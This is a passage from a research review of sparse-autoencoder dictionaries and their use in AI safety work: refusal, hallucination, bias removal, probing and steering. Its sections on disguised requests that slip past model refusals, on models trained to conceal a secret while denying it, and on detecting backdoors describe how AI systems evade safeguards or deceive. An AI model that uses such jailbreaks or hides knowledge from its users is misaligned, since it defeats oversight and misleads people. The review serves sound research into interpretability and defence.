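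The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one "unknown" feature was active on a made-up player, Wilson Brown, and on the film title "20 Angry Men". Its "known" counterpart was active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men". As a check, Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the "unknown" features were active more often on these titles and the "known" features less often.

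The researchers then steered the chat version of each model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time. Editing the weights so the model could no longer add that feature's direction to its activations greatly reduced its refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about one unknown entity, Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly on average. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama.

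The features also affected the attention heads that fetch facts about a name. In the unmodified model, these heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to famous names.

The steering results call for some caution because Ferrando and colleagues added directions about twice as large as the activations. A successful edit can also work through a route the model doesn't normally use, which Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate with an example based on earlier work by Makelov, Lange and Nanda.

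Suppose an activation has three numbers, and the output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so their outputs are 1 and 0. If a researcher copies A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B, the activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and the output becomes 1, the same as A's. The original outputs differed only because of the third number, which the edit did not change, so the match wrongly suggests that the copied direction explains the difference. Removing the same direction from A is just as misleading, because it leaves (1, −1, 1) and an output of 0, the same as B's.

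The attention results suggest that the entity features are not artefacts, because the difference between known and unknown names was there before anyone edited the model.

In a separate experiment, Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that predict wrong answers. They used an older chat model, Gemma 2B, and a dictionary from outside Gemma Scope. The most predictive feature was active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, it would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

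A published dictionary was convenient for this study but probably not essential. The researchers already had labels for known and unknown entities, so they could have trained a probe on players and tested it on songs. In earlier work they cite, probe results on entity names correlated with how accurately the model answered questions about those names. The dictionary let them search every layer without training anything, and they could look up its features' other uses on Neuronpedia.

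A more recent study, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), found less when it compared 147 refusals with 402 wrong answers using a dictionary of 32,768 features. The direction that separated them broke down into features for hedging, official-sounding language, politeness and apology. Only one feature produced the opening word that carried the causal effect, and no feature marked confabulation. In that model, the dictionary described the style of a refusal better than whether the model was about to make something up.

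### Removing a classifier's reliance on gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues worked on a different problem: a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. Their paper came out a few months before Gemma Scope, and they trained their own dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a very small research model. They described training SAEs as the main bottleneck to using their method on larger models and expected public releases to help.

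The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses based on short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do equally well by learning gender instead of profession. They wanted to correct this without any data that separated the two.

Their method, called SHIFT, starts by finding the features that affect the classifier's answers. The effect of a feature is the change in some measure m, such as the classifier's error, when the feature's strength changes from a to a′. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they estimate the change from the gradient:

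$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

If a feature has a strength of 4 and m rises by 0.5 for each unit of strength, switching the feature off should lower m by about 2. An estimate from a single gradient can be inaccurate when the relationship is curved, so the researchers averaged the gradient at ten points between the feature's original and changed strengths.

This gave a circuit of 67 features. The researchers read the texts that activated each one and judged 55 to be unrelated to profession. One of these promoted female-associated words in biographies of women. The researchers switched off all 55. In one version, they then retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

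The table gives the accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The worst group is the one of these four with the lowest accuracy. A gender accuracy of 50% means that the classifier's answers carry no information about gender.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
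| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| With the 55 most gender-related neurons disabled | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers could not apply SHIFT to neurons because they found almost none of them interpretable. For the neuron result in the table, they used the balanced data to help choose neurons, whereas SHIFT never used that data.

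A follow-up post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, offers a simpler explanation for much of the improvement, that it comes from removing features for individual words. Switching off only the ten features in the first dictionary, which is applied to individual words before any layer has processed them, gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Training on biographies with the pronouns and gendered titles deleted also produced an unbiased classifier, without using a dictionary.

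So this task didn't need an SAE. The best argument for SHIFT is that someone reading the features could discover that gender is the problem, whereas deleting gendered words only works if you already know that. But Marks and colleagues chose the dataset because of its gender bias, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone who didn't know about the bias would have found it. A fairer test would not tell the people reading the features about the bias.

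A shared suite would make more difference for larger models. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried a similar approach on Gemma 2 9B, which has about 130 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They switched off selected SAE features, aiming to reduce stereotypes without damaging the model's ability to recognise demographic groups. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output worked for race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise names. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by correlation worked better.

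### Why models refuse harmful requests

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations controls much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They found it without an SAE, by taking the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to investigate what makes up that direction in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

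For each of seven categories of harmful request, the researchers searched the features closest to the refusal direction for those that most influenced how a reply begins. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and the researchers treated these as refusal features. They treated the rest, which appeared in only some categories, as features for kinds of harm, such as violence or drugs.

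The harm features seem to drive the refusal features. When the researchers suppressed the harm features, the refusal features became 48% weaker in Gemma and 51% weaker in Llama. Suppressing a random set of features 100 times as large weakened them by only 5% and 19%. This suggests that harm features activate when the model reads a word like "bomb", and then activate refusal features at the end of the prompt.

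That sequence helps explain why disguised requests sometimes get through. Yeo and colleagues compared disguised requests that the models answered with plain versions that they refused. The table shows how much weaker each group of features was in the disguised version. For comparison, it also includes disguised requests that failed to produce a harmful answer.

| Model | Features | Disguise succeeded | Disguise failed |
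|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal | 73% weaker | 18% weaker |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 49% weaker | 30% weaker |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal | 40% weaker | 10% weaker |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 10% weaker | 5% weaker |

In Llama, the harm features stayed nearly as strong even when the disguise worked. The model apparently still detected the harm but didn't act on it. If so, a monitor that reads the model's activations could catch some requests that the model fails to refuse.

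Yeo and colleagues also compared a probe on the refusal features with an ordinary probe on the full activations. They trained both on plain requests and tested them on disguised requests that the models had failed to refuse. On Gemma, the refusal-feature probe classified 85% of the disguised requests correctly and the ordinary probe 52%. On Llama, the figures were 66% and 3%.

The test measured whether a probe could detect how the model had treated a request. The model had treated the disguised requests as harmless, so "harmless" was the correct answer for them. The ordinary probe on Llama classified 97% of them as harmful, which counts as failure on this test but is what a safety filter should do. The result is good evidence that the refusal features track the model's own decision, but little evidence about which probe would make the better filter.

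The study has other limits. The researchers considered only features close to the refusal direction, so they may have missed others. Their dictionaries came from base models, and some of the features they found were hard to interpret.

The dictionary's main contribution was separating harm from refusal, which required dictionaries for many layers. Detecting or measuring refusal doesn't require a dictionary. Two simple directions might also partly separate the two, one from comparing harmful and harmless requests and the other from comparing refused and answered ones.

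The later paper *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ready-made SAEs to study whether all refusals are alike, separating features that several categories of refusal share from features specific to one. It finds these features with a version of the score from Ferrando and colleagues' hallucination study. This version compares how often a feature is active on harmful requests that the model refused and on harmless ones that it answered. The method was easy to reuse because it needs only a dictionary and two sets of prompts.

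### Finding out what a model conceals

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. They tested which methods could help a second, smaller model, the auditor, discover the information. The researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the secrets.

They chose models that already had public SAEs. Two of the settings used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia's labels. The other needed a model that could decode Base64, a simple way of encoding text, so they used Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's dictionary. That dictionary covered only layer 50, so they could only examine features from that layer.

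| Setting | What the model concealed | What the auditor had to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word that it gave hints about, such as "gold" | The word, in one guess |
| Secret instruction | An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | The instruction, in five guesses |
| User gender | Whether the user was male or female | The gender, in one guess |

Some methods used the model's activations. The SAE method listed the most informative features and gave the auditor their labels, or the tokens closest to their directions. It scored each feature by its average strength at chosen positions in the prompt, multiplied by a factor that favours rare features:

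$$\text{score} = \text{average strength} \times \log\frac{1}{\text{share of tokens on which the feature is active}}$$

Neuronpedia's cat feature, which is active on one in 565 tokens, would have a factor of 6.3. A feature active on half of all tokens would have a factor of 0.7, so it would need to be nine times as strong to get the same score.

Another method, the logit lens, needs no dictionary. It converts an activation from a middle layer directly into next-token predictions, as if that layer were the last. In the gender setting, these predictions could include words for women while the model was generating a denial that it knew the user's gender.

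Both methods helped the auditor in most settings when the user asked ordinary questions. The same information from a model without the secret was mostly useless or misleading, which suggests that the methods were detecting the secret itself. Lists of tokens helped more than SAE feature labels did, probably because a token can exactly name a secret as simple as a word or a gender, while a label may be vague or wrong.

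Methods without internal access did better when the user asked for the secret directly. The most effective was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Another was to have the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret might not apply. The auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time with these methods in the secret-instruction and gender settings. Methods based on activations still beat having only the conversation, but by a smaller margin. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, in which case its activations may not contain it.

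No method worked well on direct questions in the Taboo setting, because training had suppressed the secret word itself. Asking for the word in another language improved results.

Cywiński and colleagues also found that test models like these can make interpretability methods look better than they are. For an earlier draft, they trained the Taboo and gender models only on the secret-keeping examples. This left an unusually strong trace of the secret in the activations, and the methods that read activations were unrealistically effective on the Taboo model. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations.

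Secrets that arise during long training may be harder to find than planted ones. But the auditor saw only one exchange at a time, and a person who could keep asking questions might not need any special method.

The study needed published dictionaries to test them, but an auditor with the same task could have managed without one. The logit lens doesn't require a dictionary, and neither does writing the start of the model's reply, where the developer allows it. Since the auditor already knew that the secret was the user's gender, a simple probe for gender might also have worked. A dictionary could be more valuable when an auditor doesn't know what kind of secret to look for, but the study didn't test this.

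### Tracing a computation through the whole model

The studies so far mostly examine which features matter. An attribution graph also shows how features affect one another as the model produces a particular answer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the circuit-tracer library and a site on Neuronpedia where people can create and explore these graphs. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the work with Decode Research. The work started with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the Gemma graphs use transcoders from Gemma Scope.

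The library first runs the model on a prompt and records the attention patterns and the strength of every active transcoder feature. It then substitutes the transcoders for the model's MLP blocks. Because a transcoder only approximates its MLP block's output, the library adds an error term to make up the difference.

Next, it holds the attention patterns fixed, which keeps the links between features linear. The contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature or output t is then a simple product:

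$$\text{contribution}_{s \to t} = a_s \times w_{s \to t}$$

Here a is the strength of feature s on this prompt. The weight w measures how well the direction s writes, after passing through the fixed attention patterns, matches the direction t reads. The full reading for t is the sum of the contributions from all earlier features, the error terms, the original tokens and the offsets. The library works backwards from the answer, computes these contributions, and drops those too small to matter.

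The model should complete the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The numbers below are invented to show how a graph would distinguish these two cases, and they leave out the tokens and offsets.

| From | To | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
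|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | "Texas" feature | 10 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| "State" feature | "Texas" feature | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Error terms | "Texas" feature | – | – | 0.5 |
| "Texas" feature | Output "Austin" | 5.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| "Capital" feature | Output "Austin" | 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| "Dallas" feature | Output "Austin" | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Error terms | Output "Austin" | – | – | 0.8 |

The three contributions to the "Texas" feature add up to a strength of 5.5, and the score for "Austin" is 7.0. The "Dallas" feature adds 0.5 to that score directly and 10 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.4 through the "Texas" feature. Most of its influence is therefore indirect, which supports the two-step explanation. If the model had memorised the answer, the direct contribution would be much larger.

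A graph like this is a hypothesis that the researcher still has to test on the real model. Switching off the "Texas" feature should lower the score for "Austin" by about 3.3. Replacing it with a "California" feature should make the model more likely to answer "Sacramento". The library can make these changes, but the results may differ from the prediction because attention patterns and other features can change in response.

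Real graphs are much larger and less tidy. Marks and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia-70M that explains how the model chooses a verb after phrases like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". One path detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs. The other uses features that detect the clause boundary to carry the same information past "managers". The circuit has 86 parts, some of them error terms, and accounts for only about 21% of the model's performance on the task.

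Attribution graphs can show what information moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to one token rather than another, because the library holds attention patterns fixed. Anthropic describes the graphs as a partial account of the model's steps.

A probe can't replace this method, because it can show that an activation contains information about Texas but not whether that information came from "Dallas" or led to "Austin". The method needs transcoders for every layer, which makes it the strongest case for shared suites. More of these are becoming available. Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope include transcoders, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists public ones for Qwen 3 models. However, the paper also argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If that's right, researchers could do some of this work with the model's own neurons, which need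 no extra training.

### Safety work with the newer suites

Some of the most useful work with the newer suites tests the shared resources themselves. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines whether published feature labels still hold when a text's language, script or wording changes. It uses Gemma Scope 2 on every layer of Gemma 3 27B and repeats the main analyses on two smaller Gemma models. The overall pattern also held for Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. This matters for safety because a monitor that relies on a feature labelled "threats" may miss threats in another language. The study needed published dictionaries and labels because it set out to audit them.

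Other researchers are trying to control models. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe REINS, a 2026 method for Qwen3.5 models, a family that Qwen-Scope partly covers. REINS suppresses features linked to harmful content, strengthens refusal, and decides for each input whether to intervene. Intervening selectively addresses a problem found in earlier work, where strengthening refusal on every input could damage unrelated abilities. It also makes the dictionary's contribution harder to judge, since an improvement could come from choosing better when to intervene rather than from better features. Researchers could test this by using the same rule for when to intervene with a steering direction that needs no SAE.

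Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models. In 2024, Farrell, Lau and Conmy suppressed features related to hazardous biology, with mixed results when they targeted several topics at once. They tested only questions that a model could answer correctly whatever the order of the options, which left 172 of 1,273 for one Gemma model. A later method suppresses features only when the input seems relevant to the dangerous topic. CRISP, from 2026, changes the model's weights, so the removal doesn't depend on extra software running alongside the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that these studies can't be ranked against one another because they use different tests.

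Two studies from August and September 2026 look for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They found that different features can detect the trigger, pass the signal on and control the output, and that these roles vary with the type of attack. Finding backdoors is a more promising use for a dictionary than detecting a known topic, because a defender usually doesn't know the trigger and so has no examples for training a probe. But researchers usually plant the backdoors they study, and these may be easier to find than an attacker's.

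Researchers are also applying SAEs to more routine tasks. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) uses them to monitor the topic of a conversation, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to study how fine-tuning works. A probe could probably monitor topics with less compute, but it has to be trained on a concept chosen in advance, and researchers studying fine-tuning can't always name beforehand the concepts that will change.

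## Do shared dictionaries beat simpler tools on safety tasks?

Shared dictionaries usually don't beat simpler tools when researchers already know what they want to detect or change. In the largest tests, ordinary probes detected known properties at least as well as SAE features did, and written instructions steered models better. The case for dictionaries is stronger when researchers don't know in advance what to look for, although newer tools now compete with them there too. Researchers got most of the unfavourable results using Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so these public releases have at least produced good evidence about the technique's limits.

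### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test gives both methods the same data and labels. This is easy to get wrong with SAEs, because training one takes no labels but picking a feature for a task usually does. If a researcher uses 1,000 labelled prompts to find the feature that best separates harmful from harmless requests, that feature should be compared with a probe trained on the same prompts.

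A large dictionary also makes chance matches likely. Suppose a dictionary has 131,072 meaningless features, each active on a random half of all texts, and the researcher has ten labelled texts. Each feature has a 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of matching all ten labels, so about 128 features will match perfectly by luck. Real features are active much less often, which changes the numbers, but the researcher still has to choose the feature on one set of examples and measure it on another.

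A fair comparison also requires a strong version of the simpler method. Several early results in favour of SAEs shrank or disappeared when someone improved the baseline.

### Detecting a known property

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the broadest test of probing. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope and reproduced the main results on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

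For each task, they ranked the features by how much their average strength differed between positive and negative examples:

$$d_j = \left|\,\bar{f}_j^{\,\text{positive}} - \bar{f}_j^{\,\text{negative}}\right|$$

They kept the top 16 or 128 features and trained a simple classifier on them. They scored every probe by its AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

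The study measures what a dictionary adds by comparing two hypothetical practitioners. One has five ordinary methods, from logistic regression to a small neural network. The other has the same five plus SAE probes. For each task, each practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and applies it to test data. With plenty of balanced data, the second practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and had a slightly lower average AUC than the first. An extra option can lower the average because the method that does best on validation data may do less well on test data.

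Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help in harder conditions, where using a short list of meaningful features should reduce overfitting. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", the best single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on the same prompts in French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Newer SAE designs may not fix this soon. Across eight designs published in 2023 and 2024, the later ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

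In contrast, Anthropic researchers had reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. The SAE probes used each feature's highest strength across the prompt, so that a clue in any token could count. The ordinary probes used the highest value of each number in the activation across the prompt, which works poorly because the individual numbers have no clear meaning.

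Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the apparent advantage of SAE probes, then eliminated most of it with a stronger baseline. SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when both they and ordinary probes read only the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probes could read the whole prompt. Their win rate fell to 8.7% after the researchers added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared during the project once the team looked hard for a strong baseline.

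### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on a safety task. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, whether or not the model complied.

The training data combined harmful and harmless requests. To disguise some of them, the team added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, to harmful requests and wrapped harmful-looking text in harmless instructions, such as asking how many words it contained. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless instructions. The team expected probes on a few SAE features to generalize better to this test than ordinary probes, which have more freedom to learn accidental patterns in their training data.

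The ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Combining five or more features closed most of the gap on familiar prompts, but these probes did worse than the ordinary probe on the new ones. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on little real chat, so the team trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half of the gap.

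Part of the problem was that the dictionary lost information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones.

The result's implications for SAEs in general are less clear. Smith and colleagues suggest that the dictionary may lack some of the concepts that make up harmful intent, or that harmful intent may be too loosely defined to break down into a few concepts. They add that a dictionary may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as the real signal, in which case using only a few features doesn't protect against those patterns. They were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a probe on this task. For monitoring harmful requests today, though, the ordinary probe works better and needs little compute.

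*Qwen-Scope* reports a more favourable result for classifying toxic text in 13 languages. For each language, the team used 4,000 labelled examples to find features that were active more often on toxic than clean text. The classifier flagged a text if any of these features was active on any token. In English, it reached an F1 score above 0.90 for both Qwen models tested. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that were toxic with the share of toxic texts that the classifier flagged.

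The team says it trained no additional classifier, but it used 4,000 labels, which are enough to train a probe, and it reports no probe result for English to compare against. It also chose the layer that scored best on the test examples, which slightly inflates the score. The result shows that a handful of features can detect toxicity well, and a reviewer can trace every decision to a feature and a token, but it doesn't show that the features detect toxicity better than a probe would.

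### Steering

The main steering benchmark is AxBench, which Wu and colleagues introduced in January 2025. Its title says that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe how it works. A model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, while the steering method tries to make it bring in a concept, such as baseball. A second model rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

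$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{fluency}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{concept}}}$$

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero, so a method gets no credit for incoherent text, even if it is on topic.

Prompting, which means telling the model to include the concept, did much better than every other method. SAE steering also did worse than several simple methods that change activations or weights. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, was one of the stronger alternatives.

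One reply is that AxBench used the wrong features because it relied on Neuronpedia's labels. A feature can respond to text about baseball without making the model write about baseball. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAEs steer well with the right features, and proposed an "output score" to find features that affect what the model writes.

Jørgensen and Hansen instead chose features by running posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and looking for Gemma Scope features that matched the tags users had given the posts. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all of them. On several forums, the average score was about as high as AxBench's score for LoRA, but still below prompting. When they steered with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia labels,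 they got roughly the same poor results as AxBench.

So AxBench underrated the features in Gemma Scope. Arad and colleagues' score explains little of the difference, because removing it from the method changed the results only modestly. The labels seem to matter more, and so does the selection of features, since the chosen features steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels.

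The comparison with LoRA is less convincing. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the AxBench paper, which used different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts seem to have been easier, because prompting also scored higher on them. They also tested only concepts for which the dictionary had a good match, so their results are weak evidence of how well it would work for a user who has a particular concept in mind. A like-for-like test would train LoRA and compute an average-difference direction using the same Stack Exchange tags.

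Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend feature steering for products. They describe it as controlled damage to the model and think its value is in research, for confirming what a feature does. They also argue that comparing it with prompting is somewhat unfair, since developers train models to follow instructions. That is a good point about how to interpret the benchmark when evaluating SAEs as science, but it doesn't help someone who just wants to change the model's behavior.

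Other steering results leave the question open. *Qwen-Scope* gives two examples, stopping a model from slipping into Chinese and making it write in a classical Chinese style, but doesn't compare either with prompting. He et al. used their own dictionaries to steer refusals in Qwen3 chat models, and conclude only that selected features can support this kind of change.

### Would a random dictionary do as well?

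One way to test whether a feature with a sensible label reveals something about the model is to see whether a dictionary that has learned very little also produces sensible-looking features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with versions in which they fixed or restricted some of the weights.

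In one version, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values and only the encoder was trained. In another, the encoder stayed random. In a third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. The table gives results for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B. Guessing would score 0.50 on the probing tests. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language people speak there.

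| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

For the same design, a judge model using automatic labels also predicted where features would be active almost as accurately for the dictionary with near-random directions (88%) as for the trained one (90%).

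The table doesn't fully support Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the restricted versions match trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best of the three restricted versions for each measure, but no single version does well on all of them. In their significance tests across models, layers and designs, the trained SAE was better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. They also trained their dictionaries on 500 million tokens, at most an eighth as many as Gemma Scope used, and longer training might widen the gap.

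"Near random" is also a looser restriction than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point **r** can have the form

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where **u** is any direction at right angles to **r**. If **u** is a real concept of the model's, the feature has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that concept. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's activations, which have 2,304 numbers, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The restricted dictionary could therefore learn a lot. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31. At that setting, causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

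Even so, the fully random versions show that some common evidence is weak. If a dictionary with random directions scores 0.69 on single-feature probing, a score of 0.72 is little evidence that training found the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the technique.

Heap and colleagues had raised a related worry in 2025 by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. According to Korznikov and colleagues' summary, the SAEs found features even though the transformers had learned nothing. An untrained model still receives different numbers for different words, so a feature can respond consistently to a word. A tidy set of activating texts may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned to compute. Steering tests avoid part of this problem because they check that a feature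 changes the output.

### Finding what nobody has labelled

Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. That would explain why SAEs do badly in the tests above, which all begin with a known target.

Faults in datasets provide some of the best evidence for this view. While preparing their test of harmful intent, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the dictionary features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless data contained questions. They weren't sure they would have noticed this fault with probes alone. Cleaning the data also helped the ordinary probe, so the final comparison understates how useful the dictionary was to them.

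Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a feature that separated human text from ChatGPT's responded mostly to punctuation, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Another feature, active on ungrammatical sentences, repeatedly failed to match the labels in a widely used grammar dataset. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, this single feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe.

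They then found they could have spotted both faults without an SAE. An ordinary probe trained on the grammar data flagged many of the same mislabelled sentences. The other probe activated most on punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text.

Dictionaries still have two advantages in this kind of work. First, a dictionary can list many separate features that differ between two sets of texts, while a probe gives one direction that may mix several causes. Second, because dictionaries are shared, a researcher can look up a suspicious feature on Neuronpedia straight away. Smith and colleagues add that the dictionary doesn't have to belong to the model under study. Anyone can check a dataset for faults by running it through Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope before training a different model on it.

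But a dictionary can only reveal concepts it contains. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. Real models may differ, but this is a concern for safety work because a dangerous behaviour may involve a concept that rarely appears in the training text.

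SAEs have also clearly beaten other methods in a few cases where the target was known in advance. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues switched off SAE features to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, and this worked better than the alternatives when labelled data was scarce. Smith and colleagues regard such cases as somewhat niche, because an SAE can easily capture a concept as simple as a regular expression.

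### Why Google DeepMind released a second suite

After the test on harmful intent, the DeepMind team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues write that this result alone would not have been enough to justify the change. Other groups had found similar results for probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), and convincing successes were rare. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, extended that judgement to transcoders and crosscoders, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

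Nine months later, the company released Gemma Scope 2, which includes transcoders and crosscoders. All six people who wrote its technical paper had also co-written the March post.

The two decisions are compatible, because a team can doubt that a tool will transform its field and still think it worth supplying to the people who use it. In March, the team had given up trying to build better SAEs, but it said it would keep them as a tool and was still excited about using them to debug mysterious behaviour. McDougall and colleagues say they released the new suite in response to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models behave and to trace multi-step computations. They mostly reused the training method of the first suite.

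In the paper's list of open problems, the researchers say they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". They want people to use the suite to explain strange behaviour, work out why jailbreaks succeed, study reasoning that doesn't match a model's stated steps, and look for hidden goals in auditing games. They also want outsiders to test whether the suite is any better than simpler tools, by comparing SAE steering directly with ordinary steering vectors and by finding tasks for measuring SAEs against simple baselines.

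### Using dictionaries to develop models

*Qwen-Scope* makes the most ambitious case for everyday use of features. The Qwen team used them for steering and classification, and also to compare benchmarks, write safety training data, and discourage unwanted language switching and repetition during training.

Directly measuring whether a benchmark has more questions than it needs requires testing many models on it. The benchmark study instead tracked how quickly additional questions stopped activating new features. If a random half of the questions activates nearly all the features that the full set does, the other half is probably redundant. Across 17 benchmarks, this estimate had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with redundancy measured directly by testing 26 versions of a model.

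The team also compared what different benchmarks test. The competition mathematics benchmark MATH activates 63% of the features that the grade-school benchmark GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of those MATH activates. This result fits common sense, and finding it did not require running an evaluation.

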